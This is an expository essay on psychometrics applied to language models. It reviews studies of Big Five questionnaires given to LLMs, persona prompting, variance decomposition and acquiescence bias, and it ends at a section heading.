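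Long conversations can also change how a model behaves. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which emotional conversations shifted models' internal activity away from what is typical of the Assistant, and the models behaved less like the Assistant. This could mean that another character replaced the Assistant, or that the same weights produced different behaviour in an unusual situation. The second description is easier to test, because a researcher can check whether the drift recurs and whether other models drift less.

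For most purposes, it is most practical to attribute traits to the weights together with the system prompt and sampling settings, which I'll call a configuration. A researcher can specify a configuration exactly and run it as often as necessary. Characters may still explain why a configuration behaves as it does. But if a change in behaviour is our only reason for saying that one character has replaced another, no change in behaviour could count against a claim about the first character.

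### The case against the transfer

Researchers can agree on what to measure in a model and still disagree about whether to call it "personality". Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren’t Human*, argue against using the word. They compare six defining characteristics of personality traits from the psychological literature with researchers' findings from giving models Big Five questionnaires. They conclude that models fully meet none of the six.

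| Characteristic | Evidence from models | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traits are internal factors | Some studies find coherent answers; others find that answers change with the test's format | Mixed, with many researchers sceptical |
| They are stable over time | Some repeated tests give similar scores, but one study finds limited stability | Inconclusive |
| They are consistent over situations | Scores change with wording, assigned personas and conversation partners | Minimal support |
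| They differ between individuals | Most models score high on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, and low on neuroticism | Limited support |
| They influence and predict behaviour | Prompted personas change some behaviour, but self-descriptions often fail to predict it | Mixed |
| They summarise behaviour well | Items about parties or belongings don't apply, and models often refuse to answer | Not met |

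A language model's answers to a personality questionnaire can change when a prompt assigns it a persona or makes trivial changes to the wording of the questions. An actress who fills in a questionnaire as Lady Macbeth hasn't changed her own personality, and a model's answers under a persona tell us just as little about how it usually behaves. Changes under trivial rewording are much stronger evidence against a consistent trait, because replacing a word with a synonym shouldn't make a respondent less conscientious.

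Stability over time is also weaker evidence of a trait in a model than in a person, who could change over ten years. If a model's weights, settings and preceding text are fixed, the probabilities of its possible answers are fixed too, apart from small numerical differences between computers. A retest under identical conditions will therefore almost always give similar results, provided the researcher averages over enough samples. To find out whether a model has a stable trait, researchers need to vary the situation.

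The similarity between models' profiles makes it hard to describe a particular model. If nearly every assistant scores high on agreeableness, a high score does little to distinguish one from another. Models could still differ in small but reliable ways, and a questionnaire written for people may be too coarse to detect those differences.

I think the sixth criterion is the strongest part of the argument, but it counts against the human five factors, not against dispositions in general. Zierahn and colleagues themselves accept that models may have stable characteristics of their own that meet all six criteria, and they suggest examples such as how strictly a model follows instructions and how readily it adapts.

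### What a behavioural definition leaves out

On the weaker reading, a trait is a summary of what an individual usually does, so a model can have one without having an inner life. We can find out whether a model tends to correct users' mistakes without knowing whether it feels or believes anything, just as biologists can find that some guppies are more sociable than others.

Chalmers takes a similar approach to beliefs and desires. He says that language models have "quasi-beliefs", meaning that we can interpret their behaviour as if they had the beliefs, and leaves open whether they have real ones. Keeling and Street go further and argue that if we can predict a conversation more efficiently by attributing beliefs to a character than by using any lower-level description, then on one plausible theory of mind the character really has those beliefs. We can apply their test of predictive value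 to traits without accepting their conclusion about minds.

This reply limits what trait terms can describe and explain. Neuroticism is largely about feeling anxious and low, but on a behavioural reading it can only cover how often a model's text expresses worry or distress. Inferring a feeling from the text would need separate evidence. Saying that a model objected because it is blunt is also as circular as the explanation of Paul's party-going, unless someone finds a common cause of its blunt replies inside the model.

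The behavioural definition also keeps most of Zierahn and colleagues' other conditions. A tendency that disappears when someone rewords the question isn't a trait under any definition.

### Differences between individuals and structure within them

Even if models have traits, the five factors may not describe how any single model works, just as they may not describe how any single person works. Psychologists found the factors by looking at how people differ from one another, and *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (Borsboom et al., 2009) explains why such a pattern needn't hold inside an individual.

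If coffee made everyone who drank it more neurotic, but calm people drank more of it, each person's neuroticism would rise with coffee even though the heaviest coffee drinkers were the least neurotic. A researcher who only compared people with one another would wrongly conclude that coffee makes a person less neurotic.

The same can happen with factors. In a simulation that Borsboom describes, the psychologist Peter Molenaar and two colleagues gave each simulated person a different factor structure, with up to four factors governing how that person's behaviour varied over time. In a factor analysis of the differences between these people, one factor was still enough to account for the data. Yet most of the individuals didn't have a one-factor structure, and those who did had different loadings from those in the analysis. This can happen because correlations across people partly reflect differences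 in their averages, whereas correlations within a person reflect departures from that person's average.

Borsboom concludes that the replications of the Big Five are compatible with almost any structure within individuals. For the loadings to apply within individuals, everyone would need the same structure over time, and differences in people's average answers to an item would have to come only from differences in the trait. Full equivalence would require even more. For example, if 20 per cent of people score above 115 on an intelligence test, each person would have to score above 115 on 20 per cent of occasions.

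Borsboom once held that differences in a trait could cause differences in scores between people without the trait causing anything within a single person. The philosopher Weinberger challenged this view, arguing that if the variable behind a set of scores is a cause, it must act within the individual. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) responds to that argument. Part of this dispute is easier to test in language models, because a researcher can alter the internal activity of one model and see whether its answers change.

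### Three populations of models

A factor analysis of language models needs a population, which researchers can construct in at least three ways. They can use different models, one model given many persona prompts, or repeated samples from the same model.

The correlation between two traits, such as warmth and frankness, can depend on what we compare. Across different models, the two might correlate positively if developers who train carefully for one also train carefully for the other. Across persona prompts, they might correlate negatively because the prompts include gentle friends and harsh critics. Across repeated answers to one question, they might be unrelated, with both varying slightly at random. These hypothetical results wouldn't contradict one another, because the first would reflect developers' choices, the second the characters a model can play, and the third chance in sampling.

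Results from a population of persona prompts are especially easy to misread. A model trained on a lot of text about people has probably learned that organised characters also tend to be punctual. If researchers ask it to play a thousand characters and recover the five factors, they have good evidence that it can reproduce how human traits correlate, but they haven't shown that its own default behaviour varies along those dimensions.

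*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, so that persona and situation together predict behaviour. It also describes the view that post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers. If that view is right, the Assistant could combine tendencies that seldom occur together in one person, which is a reason to doubt that the patterns among human traits hold for it.

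Comparing different models comes closest to what psychologists did with people, but models are not as independent of each other as unrelated people are. Fifty variants of the same base model are like one large family, and any factors found among them may reflect how developers modified that base model.

### Separating the model from the situation

The equation for people's behaviour in different situations works equally well with models in place of people:

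score = overall mean + model + situation + model-by-situation + noise

The model-by-situation interaction is whatever is specific to one model in one situation, and noise is the variation across repeats of the same test.

In an invented example, a judge rates from 0 to 10 how firmly three models push back when a user gets a date wrong, shares a weak business plan, or repeats a false claim after being corrected.

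| | Wrong date | Weak plan | Repeated claim | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Model B | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Model C | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Average | 6.33 | 5.33 | 4.33 | 5.33 |

Model A's average is 0.33 below the overall mean, and the wrong date raises scores by 1. Together these terms predict 5.33 − 0.33 + 1 = 6 for model A with the wrong date. The actual score is 8, which leaves 2 for the interaction and noise.

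To compare the terms across the whole table, we square each one and add up the squares over the nine cells. The squared deviations from the overall mean add up to 56. Differences between models account for 2 of this (about 4%), differences between situations for 6 (about 11%), and the remainder for 48 (about 86%). The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.

Models A and B both average 5 but have opposite profiles. A objects to the wrong date but gives in when the user insists, while B does the reverse. Reporting only the average as a trait score would hide this difference, which a user might want to know about. Model C scores one point higher than A in every situation, so their rank order stays the same.

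The percentages also depend on which models are in the table. Without model B, the situation accounts for 96 per cent of the sum of squares, the model still accounts for 4 per cent, and the interaction disappears. The remaining two models now look perfectly consistent relative to each other, though their behaviour hasn't changed. As with people, a large effect of the situation doesn't count against a trait, but a large interaction does, because it means that the models change rank from one situation to another.

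With only one score per cell, however, the researcher can't tell the interaction from noise. Model B's 2 might be its usual response to a wrong date or one unlucky sample. If all nine scores were noise, the split would average 25 per cent for the model, 25 for the situation and 50 for the remainder, so even 86 per cent isn't conclusive in such a small table. The researcher has to run each cell several times in fresh conversations. Rewording each situation slightly also helps, because at temperature 0 the repeated answers would otherwise be nearly identical and the noise would seem to vanish.

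Repeats can't replace a variety of situations. If a researcher samples k situations from a wider range and runs each one n times, the reliability of a model's average is

V(model) / (V(model) + V(interaction)/k + V(noise)/(kn))

where V is the variance of each term. Suppose the three variances are 1, 4 and 5. With three situations and 100 runs of each, the reliability is .43. With 30 situations and ten runs of each, it is .87. Both designs use 300 runs, but the first spends most of them measuring the same few situations very precisely.

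### A working definition

A trait in a language model is a relatively lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across a range of situations, to a degree that distinguishes the model from others. To be testable, a claim about a trait must specify the model's configuration, the situations and the population it is compared with. A testable version of "Model C is blunt" would be "With its default system prompt, this version of model C corrects users' mistakes more firmly than most current assistants do, on medical, legal and everyday questions."

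The claim that model C has more of the trait than the other models would be false if its lead disappeared in new situations from the same range. It would also be false if the ranking changed whenever the topic did, provided that each topic gave the models a reason to object and there were enough runs to rule out noise. If rewording that kept the meaning reversed the ranking, the original scores would have reflected the wording. And if the scores came from a questionnaire but didn't predict how firmly model C corrected real mistakes, they would be evidence only about how it answers questionnaires.

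One polite reply from model C wouldn't refute the claim. Neither would its replies under a prompt telling it to play a flatterer, because that prompt creates a different configuration. An updated version of the model would need its own test.

A narrower claim about a model's behavior can also be true even if the model doesn't have the general trait. If repeated runs reproduced the opposite profiles of models A and B, neither model would be firmer in general, but we could still expect B to hold its position when a user insists and A to give way.

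## Giving personality questionnaires to language models

The quickest way to get trait scores for a language model is to give it a personality questionnaire written for people. A researcher puts each statement, such as "I am the life of the party", into a prompt, asks for a rating from 1 to 5, and combines the ratings as a psychologist would. With a little care over the prompt, almost any model will produce scores this way, but it is much harder to find out whether the scores measure anything.

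In one of the first attempts, in 2022, Miotto and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 an inventory for HEXACO, a six-factor scheme that includes honesty-humility, and its answers were inconsistent. Pellert and colleagues extended the approach to questionnaires about values and moral views. *PersonaLLM* (2023) told models which Big Five traits to portray, then had them fill in the BFI and write stories. The BFI scores matched the assigned traits, and human readers could identify some of the traits from the stories with up to 80 per cent accuracy, but they were much less accurate when they knew that an AI had written the stories.

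### Making one model into 1,250 respondents

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) applied the standards that psychologists use for a new test. The version published in a journal in 2025 covered 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Six were base models, and the other twelve were instruction-tuned, meaning they had been post-trained to follow instructions. Six of the tuned models matched a base model in family and size.

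Psychologists calculate reliability and validity from differences between respondents. A model that answers one fixed prompt is a single respondent, so there are no differences to analyse. Serapio-García and colleagues created variation in the responses by changing the text around each questionnaire item.

| Part of the prompt | Example | Versions | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short biography to match | likes mushroom ravioli, works in an animal shelter | 50 | to make the answers vary |
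| Opening phrase | "Thinking about the statement," | 5 | to check that wording doesn't matter |
| Item | "I value cooperation over competition" | 419 | to measure a trait or something related to it |
| Answer scale | 1 = "very inaccurate" to 5 = "very accurate" | 5 for each test | to check that wording doesn't matter |

The researchers combined 50 biographies, five opening phrases and five versions of the scale, and treated each of the 1,250 combinations as a respondent. Every respondent answered all 419 items, for a total of 523,750 answers per model. The researchers used the same combinations in every test, so they could pair a respondent's score on one test with its score on another, as they would for a person who had taken both.

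They presented each item in a separate prompt. Some earlier researchers had written the inventory as an interview transcript, in which the model's first answers could shape its later ones.

For the PaLM models, Serapio-García and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers and recorded the most probable. They couldn't always see those probabilities for other models, so they used software that restricted the output to the permitted answers and chose the most likely one. Both procedures are equivalent to sampling at temperature 0. They don't record the less likely answers, but they ensure that differences between respondents come from the prompts rather than from chance. The researchers acknowledge that freely generated text might give a more realistic estimate of how a model behaves.

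The main inventory was the 300-item IPIP-NEO. The researchers also used the 44-item BFI, a second measure of the same five traits, to assess convergent and discriminant validity. The remaining items, used to assess criterion validity, came from 11 scales for things that correlate with the Big Five in people: positive and negative mood, four aspects of aggression, three values and two kinds of creative self-image.

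### A weak model and a strong one

The effect of instruction tuning is easiest to see in Google's PaLM family. PaLM 62B is a base model with 62 billion weights, Flan-PaLM 62B is the instruction-tuned version of it, and Flan-PaLM 540B is a larger tuned model.

| | PaLM 62B | Flan-PaLM 62B | Flan-PaLM 540B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability of the IPIP-NEO | alpha from −.55 to .67 | mid to high .90s | rated "excellent" |
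| Average correlation between the two inventories, same trait | .05 | .87 | .90 |
| Average size of the correlation, different traits | .29 | .46 | .39 |
| Gap between the two | −.24 | .41 | .51 |

A negative alpha means that scores on items from the same scale tend to move in opposite directions, as can happen when a respondent agrees both that it is outgoing and that it is quiet. PaLM 62B also failed the comparison between inventories, because its IPIP-NEO score for a trait was more closely related to its BFI scores for other traits than to its BFI score for the same trait.

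The base models from the other families did no better. The largest Llama 2 base model had an average convergent correlation of .00, while the smallest tuned one, with a tenth as many weights, reached .59. Larger models did better only if they had been tuned. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) also found that post-training makes self-reports more stable.

The discriminant results are weaker than the convergent ones. Serapio-García and colleagues required an average gap of at least .40 between same-trait and different-trait correlations, and only five of the 18 models reached it. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT, had a convergent correlation of .84 but a gap of only .28, so its scores for supposedly different traits correlated at about .56 in absolute size. Perhaps its respondents differed partly in how favourably they described themselves overall,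 which would affect all five traits at once.

On the criterion tests, Flan-PaLM 540B showed the pattern expected in people. Its conscientiousness scores correlated .74 with valuing achievement, .73 with valuing conformity and .59 with valuing security. In PaLM 62B, openness correlated negatively with creativity, although the correlation is positive in people.

However, all 11 criteria were themselves questionnaires. A student's grades are evidence about conscientiousness because they don't come from the student's self-description. When a model gives high ratings to both "anxious" and "nervous" items, it may only have learned that people use these words together. The scoring rule also counted a correlation as a success if it matched or exceeded the human one. A correlation well above the human figure might instead mean that the model's answers follow an exaggerated stereotype, such as that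 every conscientious person loves rules.

### What differences between simulated respondents can show

All of these correlations describe variation within a single model, where the respondents are personas created by prompts. Some of the biographies almost state the trait being measured. One person is "usually very shy", another has depression and anxiety and rarely goes out, and a third mentions that people notice how organized they are. The 1,250 respondents are also based on only 50 biographies, so there are far fewer distinct characters than the sample size suggests.

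Suppose two models each answer as a shy editor and as an outgoing bartender. On both inventories, each model gives the editor an extraversion score of 2 and the bartender a 4. The two inventories agree perfectly within each model, even though the two models have identical scores. If the second model scored both characters half a point higher, the correlations would stay the same, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change a correlation. High reliability and validity in this design therefore don't show whether the models differ, or by how much.

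The results support a narrower conclusion, that a tuned model can answer 300 separately presented items as one coherent character would, and that a second inventory will give much the same description of that character. Researchers can therefore use an inventory to check which character a prompt has produced. They need other evidence to claim that the model has a trait of its own when the prompt contains no biography.

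### Setting a trait to one of nine levels

If an inventory measures which character a model is playing, its scores should change when someone changes the character. Serapio-García and colleagues tested this with 104 trait adjectives. Most came from Goldberg's lists of opposites, such as "silent" and "talkative", and a psychometrician wrote others to cover the missing facets. The adjectives were used alone or with "a bit", "very" or "extremely", which gives four levels on each side of a neutral midpoint, nine in all.

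In the first experiment, they set one trait at a time. They combined five traits at nine levels with each of the 50 biographies, making 2,250 prompts. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the instructed level and the IPIP-NEO score had an average rank correlation of at least .80. The models differed more in how far their scores moved. From the lowest to the highest instructions, Flan-PaLM 540B's median scores shifted by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4, while the small Mistral 7B Instruct's shifted by only 0.78.

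The second experiment set all five traits at once, each to extremely high or extremely low. This was harder for every model. Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness went from 2.37 to 4.12 when agreeableness was the only target, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when the prompt also specified the other four traits. Scores for GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B still shifted by an average of at least 2.5 points.

Since a model told to be extremely talkative will unsurprisingly rate itself as talkative, Serapio-García and colleagues also had the largest model in each of four families write social media updates from the same 2,250 prompts. A separate program, developed to estimate personality from people's writing, rated the updates. Words like "happy" and "relaxing" were common in Flan-PaLM 540B's updates for very low neuroticism, as were "hate", "stressed" and "nervous" in those for very high neuroticism. The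 average rank correlation between instructed and rated trait levels ranged from .68 to .82 across the four models. The lowest correlation for a single trait was .47, for openness in Flan-PaLM 540B.

Questionnaire scores correlated .67 on average with the ratings of the posts, compared with .38 for people. Serapio-García and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire accurately captures latent personality levels that also appear in behaviour.

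This conclusion is too strong, because the same instruction shaped both the questionnaire answers and the posts. If the instructed level of a trait correlates, say, .85 with the questionnaire score and .77 with the rating of the posts (roughly the average for the four models), then the questionnaire and the posts should correlate about .85 × .77, or .65, even if nothing else connects them. That is almost all of the observed .67. The people in the comparison weren't told to show any trait to an extreme, so their correlation of .38 had to come from differences they already had. The posts are evidence that an instructed trait extends beyond the questionnaire into other writing, which matters for anyone designing a chatbot's manner by prompt, but not that a model's self-description predicts its behaviour without such instructions.

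### How models describe themselves by default

When not assigned a character, assistants tend to describe themselves in much the same flattering way. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports BFI scores for three OpenAI models, averaged over 20 runs each, alongside human averages. The last column shows how far GPT-5 is from the human average, in human standard deviations.

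| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People | GPT-5 compared with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 | +1.1 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 | +1.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 | −0.1 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 | +0.8 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 | −1.1 |

If human scores follow a bell curve, GPT-5's questionnaire answers score higher on conscientiousness than those of about 94 per cent of people. Of the five traits, only its extraversion score is close to the human average. Changing the sampling temperature, or the amount of reasoning the model does before answering, affected how much the scores varied between runs but barely changed the averages.

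The three models score almost the same on agreeableness but differ by more than half a point on conscientiousness and extraversion. Other developers' models give similar results. Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave five chatbots, including Gemini, DeepSeek and the French Le Chat, a newer version of the BFI 30 times in each language tested. According to Digital Trends' *New study finds chatbots exhibit different personality traits across languages*, the chatbots mostly described themselves as cooperative and dependable, with very little negative emotion. In English, ChatGPT-4o scored 4.74 out of 5 on open-mindedness and DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.83. With scores this close to the maximum, one model can't score much higher than another.

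An assistant trained to be helpful and calm might be describing itself accurately. It might also have learned which answers make a good impression, or tend to choose certain numbers. The averages alone can't distinguish these explanations.

### Seven chatbots and seventy people

Besides using rating scales, researchers can ask a model to describe itself in its own words and see how readers interpret the description. The psychologists Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff did this in a study published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026. According to Mainz University's press release *Chatbots with personality?*, they questioned 70 people and seven models in German: two versions of ChatGPT, Llama-3, Gemma 2, Gemini 2.5, Phi-3 and Orca 2. The people and models all completed questionnaires on the Big Five and self-esteem, then answered open questions about their interests, their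 hopes and how they behave under stress. The researchers questioned each model ten times, which gave them 70 texts by people and 70 by models.

The models again rated themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did. The release describes their profiles as fairly stable over repeated questioning. The Asharq Al-Awsat article *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟* gives a correlation of .88 between Big Five scores taken one day apart, which is similar to what psychologists find with people.

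A retest correlation in people normally measures whether they keep their rank order. According to Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026), however, only one chatbot took the test again the next day. If so, the reported correlation can't show that the seven models kept their rank order. It presumably shows that one model's pattern of high and low scores was similar on both days, which is almost automatic if the weights haven't changed. But an earlier study, *Personality testing of large language models*, found only limited stability over time, along with the same sociable, considerate kind of profile.

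Ten people and six chatbots then read the texts and rated each writer's personality. For the texts by people, Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the ratings correlated with the writers' own questionnaire scores at an average of .28 for human raters and .33 for models. Both groups did better than chance on every trait except narcissism. These correlations are modest, but the raters had only a short self-description from each writer.

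The human raters also scored the models' texts higher than the people's texts on every trait they assessed, especially emotional stability. The models therefore described themselves favourably in prose as well as on questionnaires, which makes it less likely that the rating scale alone explains the result. But the prose is still self-description, and the raters correctly identified whether a person or a machine had written a text 83 per cent of the time. They may have rated some texts as calm because they suspected a machine had written them and expected machines to be calm. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the differences between models were also clearer in the questionnaires than in the ratings of their texts, so at least some of the differences between the models' questionnaire profiles may not be visible to a reader.

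### Why researchers keep using questionnaires

Questionnaires take little work to give. Twenty runs of the BFI require only 880 one-character answers, which a researcher can collect in minutes. Psychologists have already written the items, fixed the scoring rules and tested the scales on large numbers of people. To observe how firmly a model corrects mistakes, a researcher has to write the situations, run whole conversations and decide how to judge the replies.

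Anyone can also repeat the test exactly. A model doesn't get bored by item 250, and researchers can erase its earlier answers by starting a new prompt. A company could run the same inventory before and after every update and investigate any score that moved. Even an imperfect measure of a trait would be useful for this, as long as the score changes when something worth investigating has changed.

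Inventories can also distinguish between models. The review *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* identifies reproducible, model-specific answers as the most robust finding in this literature. In one study it covers, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Advanced and Grok produced reliably different profiles.

Perhaps the best argument for giving personality questionnaires to language models is that the method can fail. The base models in Serapio-García and colleagues' study wrote fluent text but produced incoherent trait scores, so fluency alone doesn't guarantee coherent scores. The tuned models' coherent answers are therefore a real finding that needs an explanation.

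The most attractive advantage of these questionnaires is that they let us compare models with people, but it is also the least secure. A score of 4.69 is higher than 3.55, but comparing a model's score with a person's assumes that the items work the same way for both. *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models* (2023) points out that psychologists usually have to adjust a test carefully before it is valid even for a different group of people, and reports systematic deviations in models' answers. Some items also don't apply to models at all, as Zierahn and colleagues objected.

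TRAIT, a 2024 benchmark, replaces self-descriptions with concrete choices to avoid this problem. It expands the items of two short human inventories, one for the Big Five and one for the "dark" traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, into about 8,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question describes a situation and lists several responses for the model to choose from. A question about what to do when a friend cancels a plan makes more sense for a chatbot than one about dirty dishes, and 8,000 situations cover a much wider range of behavior than 44 adjectives. However, the model still chooses from a list someone else wrote, whereas in an ordinary conversation it has to come up with the response itself.

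## Whether the scores reflect a trait or a habit of answering

A model that agrees it is outgoing may also agree that it is quiet. Those answers reflect its tendency to agree more than its extraversion. Psychologists call this a response bias, a tendency to choose one end of a scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says. Critics of giving human questionnaires to models point to response bias. They also claim that models hardly differ from one another and that the five factors don't appear in the models' answers. Any of these claims could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

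### Separating the trait from the bias

The most thorough test of response bias so far comes from Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They treat each answer as a sum:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a 1-to-5 scale), and θ is the respondent's trait level on that scale. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias b is positive if the respondent tends to choose high numbers and negative if they tend to choose low ones. Because k multiplies the trait but not the bias, a high trait level raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones, whereas a positive bias raises both.

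Over many items the noise averages out. If F is a respondent's average raw answer to the forward-keyed items and R the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed items, then

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting one from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.8 on reverse-keyed ones. Its trait estimate is 3 + 0.4/2 = 3.2, just above the midpoint, and its bias is 4.0 − 3 = +1.0. The model would have scored 4.2 and looked outgoing on a questionnaire with only the forward-keyed items, but would have scored 6 − 3.8 = 2.2 and looked shy on one with only the reverse-keyed items.

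If an inventory has equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the bias cancels and the score is the correct 3.2. More generally, if a proportion p of the items is reverse-keyed, the score is θ + (1 − 2p)b, where θ is the true score and b is the bias. Three of the BFI's eight extraversion items are reverse-keyed, so a quarter of the bias remains in the score.

### Which of the two makes respondents differ

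The same equations imply that the correlation between F and R within a group shows whether its members differ mainly in the trait or in the bias. If people differ mainly in extraversion, those who agree most with "outgoing" items will disagree most with "quiet" ones, and the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in how readily they choose high numbers, those with a high F will also have a high R, and the correlation will be positive.

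When the trait and the bias vary independently, with variances V(θ) and V(b), the covariance of F and R is V(b) − V(θ). With enough items to make the noise negligible, F and R each have a variance of V(b) + V(θ). Their correlation is therefore

r = (V(b) − V(θ)) / (V(b) + V(θ))

and the bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the systematic variance between respondents. A correlation of −1 means that bias contributes nothing, 0 means that it contributes half, and +1 means that respondents differ in nothing else.

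Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 post-trained models, 10 proprietary and 46 open-weight, and treated each model as one respondent. They presented each item in a new conversation at temperature 0. For comparison, they used existing answers from 20,993 people.

| Correlation between F and R | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
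| 56 models | +.73 | +.64 | +.81 | +.61 | +.68 |
| 20,993 people | −.73 | −.74 | −.75 | −.69 | −.82 |

For neuroticism, a correlation of +.68 means that bias accounts for (1 + .68)/2, or 84 per cent, of the variance between models. The corresponding figure for people is 9 per cent. Across the five traits, the share is 81 to 90 per cent in models and 9 to 16 per cent in people.

Five models answered all 300 items with the same number, but the correlations stayed between +.55 and +.74 when those models were excluded. Reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", which models can misread, but dropping those items made almost no difference. Among the open-weight models, the bias was only slightly smaller in larger models, and the difference was not significant for any trait.

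In the larger sample of 56 models, some favoured high numbers and others low ones. A general eagerness to agree can't explain that, and Meyer and colleagues don't claim to know what does. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all leaned towards agreement. They suggested something similar to the idea that post-training makes models agreeable towards users, and so inclined to say yes. They subtracted each model's score on reverse-keyed items from its score on forward-keyed ones, which gives twice the b in the equation above. The result was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two, compared with an average near zero among about a million people. GPT-4's figure was higher than 89 per cent of people's, so a person could easily have the same bias.

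### Why biased answers can look reliable

An inventory with only forward-keyed items can't separate trait from bias, and its high Cronbach's alpha hides the problem. Suppose that trait differences account for 10 per cent of the variance in single answers, bias for 50 per cent and noise for 40. Any two forward-keyed items then correlate .60, because trait and bias push both answers the same way. After the usual reverse scoring, a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item correlate .10 − .50 = −.40. Ten forward-keyed items therefore have an alpha of .94, while five of each kind, given to the same respondents, have an average inter-item correlation of .04 and an alpha of .32.

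Meyer and colleagues use the term "response orthogonality" for the proportion of items on which the trait and the response bias favour opposite answers. It is 0 when all the items are forward-keyed and .5 when forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are equally common. The idea also applies to tasks in which a respondent makes choices instead of describing itself. If the risky gamble is always option B, a model that favours the letter B looks like a risk-taker. To distinguish a preference for risk from a preference for B, the researcher has to make the risky gamble option A half the time.

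One study compared 29 instruments, made up of the five IPIP-NEO scales and 24 measures of risk-taking. In models, the average correlation between an instrument's items depended almost entirely on its proportion of reverse-keyed items (r = −.95). The relationship was weaker in people (r = −.41). Models' alphas ranged from .85 to .96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, but the correlations between items fell to about zero on balanced instruments, and alpha was −.52 on one behavioural task. Asking all the questions in one conversation or reversing the order of the options did not change the pattern.

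A high alpha from a mostly forward-keyed scale is therefore almost no evidence that a model has a trait. The IPIP-NEO is nearly balanced, however, so this bias can't have produced the alphas in the .90s that Serapio-García and colleagues found for tuned models answering as personas whose biographies gave them different traits. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports average BFI alphas of .79 to .86 across 11 models answering under persona prompts, about the same as in people. Models can evidently answer according to an item's content when a prompt specifies a character. The bias dominates when researchers compare different models without persona prompts.

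### Manufacturing a profile

Suppose a model has a trait level of 3 on all five dimensions and a bias of +1 toward agreeing with items. A questionnaire with forward-keyed items for conscientiousness and agreeableness and reverse-keyed items for neuroticism will give it 4, 4 and 2, the profile of a dependable, calm assistant. A questionnaire with the opposite keying will give it 2, 2 and 4, the profile of a careless, cold and anxious one. Every item in both questionnaires could come from a respected inventory. This can happen without any dishonesty, because the number of reverse-keyed items varies between inventories and between scales within one inventory.

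Meyer and colleagues scored each model twice, once from forward-keyed items and once from reverse-keyed items, to see how much its profile changed. On their index of bias across instruments, the average person scored 0.09, while models ranged from 0.15 to 0.99. Proprietary models averaged 0.23 and open-weight models 0.48. Even the Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 models had noticeably different profiles depending on which set of items was used.

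This comparison makes people look less biased than they are, because the biases of those who favour high numbers and those who favour low ones cancel out when thousands of people are averaged. The proprietary models came closer to individual people, with a typical bias that matched the human median in size on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice the median on openness and extraversion.

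### What a defender can say about the bias

The evidence is weakest for the ten proprietary models, the kind most chatbot users use. Their forward and reverse averages still correlated positively, but less strongly than those of the open-weight models, and ten models are too few for a dependable estimate. The figure of 81 to 90 per cent mainly describes the open-weight models, many of them small. The researchers queried the proprietary models in April and May 2026, so the results don't cover models released since.

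A high bias share makes it unsafe to rank models by their scores, but doesn't by itself show that models lack the trait, because the share is a ratio. Suppose every model had a conscientiousness level close to 4.5. If the variance between models was .02 for the trait and .10 for bias, bias would account for 83 per cent of the total, although "conscientious" would accurately describe every model. Most of the 56 models didn't fit this pattern, however. Their trait estimates clustered near the midpoint on all five dimensions, as they would if the content of the items had little effect on the answers.

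Stronger models don't simply give the same answer to every item. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5 averaged 4.69 on the BFI's conscientiousness scale. That scale has five forward-keyed items and four reverse-keyed ones, so a respondent who gives the same answer throughout can only score between 2.8 and 3.2. To reach 4.69, GPT-5 had to agree with nearly all of the forward-keyed items and disagree with nearly all of the reverse-keyed ones. This rules out a habit of choosing high numbers, but a habit of choosing flattering answers could still explain the score.

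### Flattering answers

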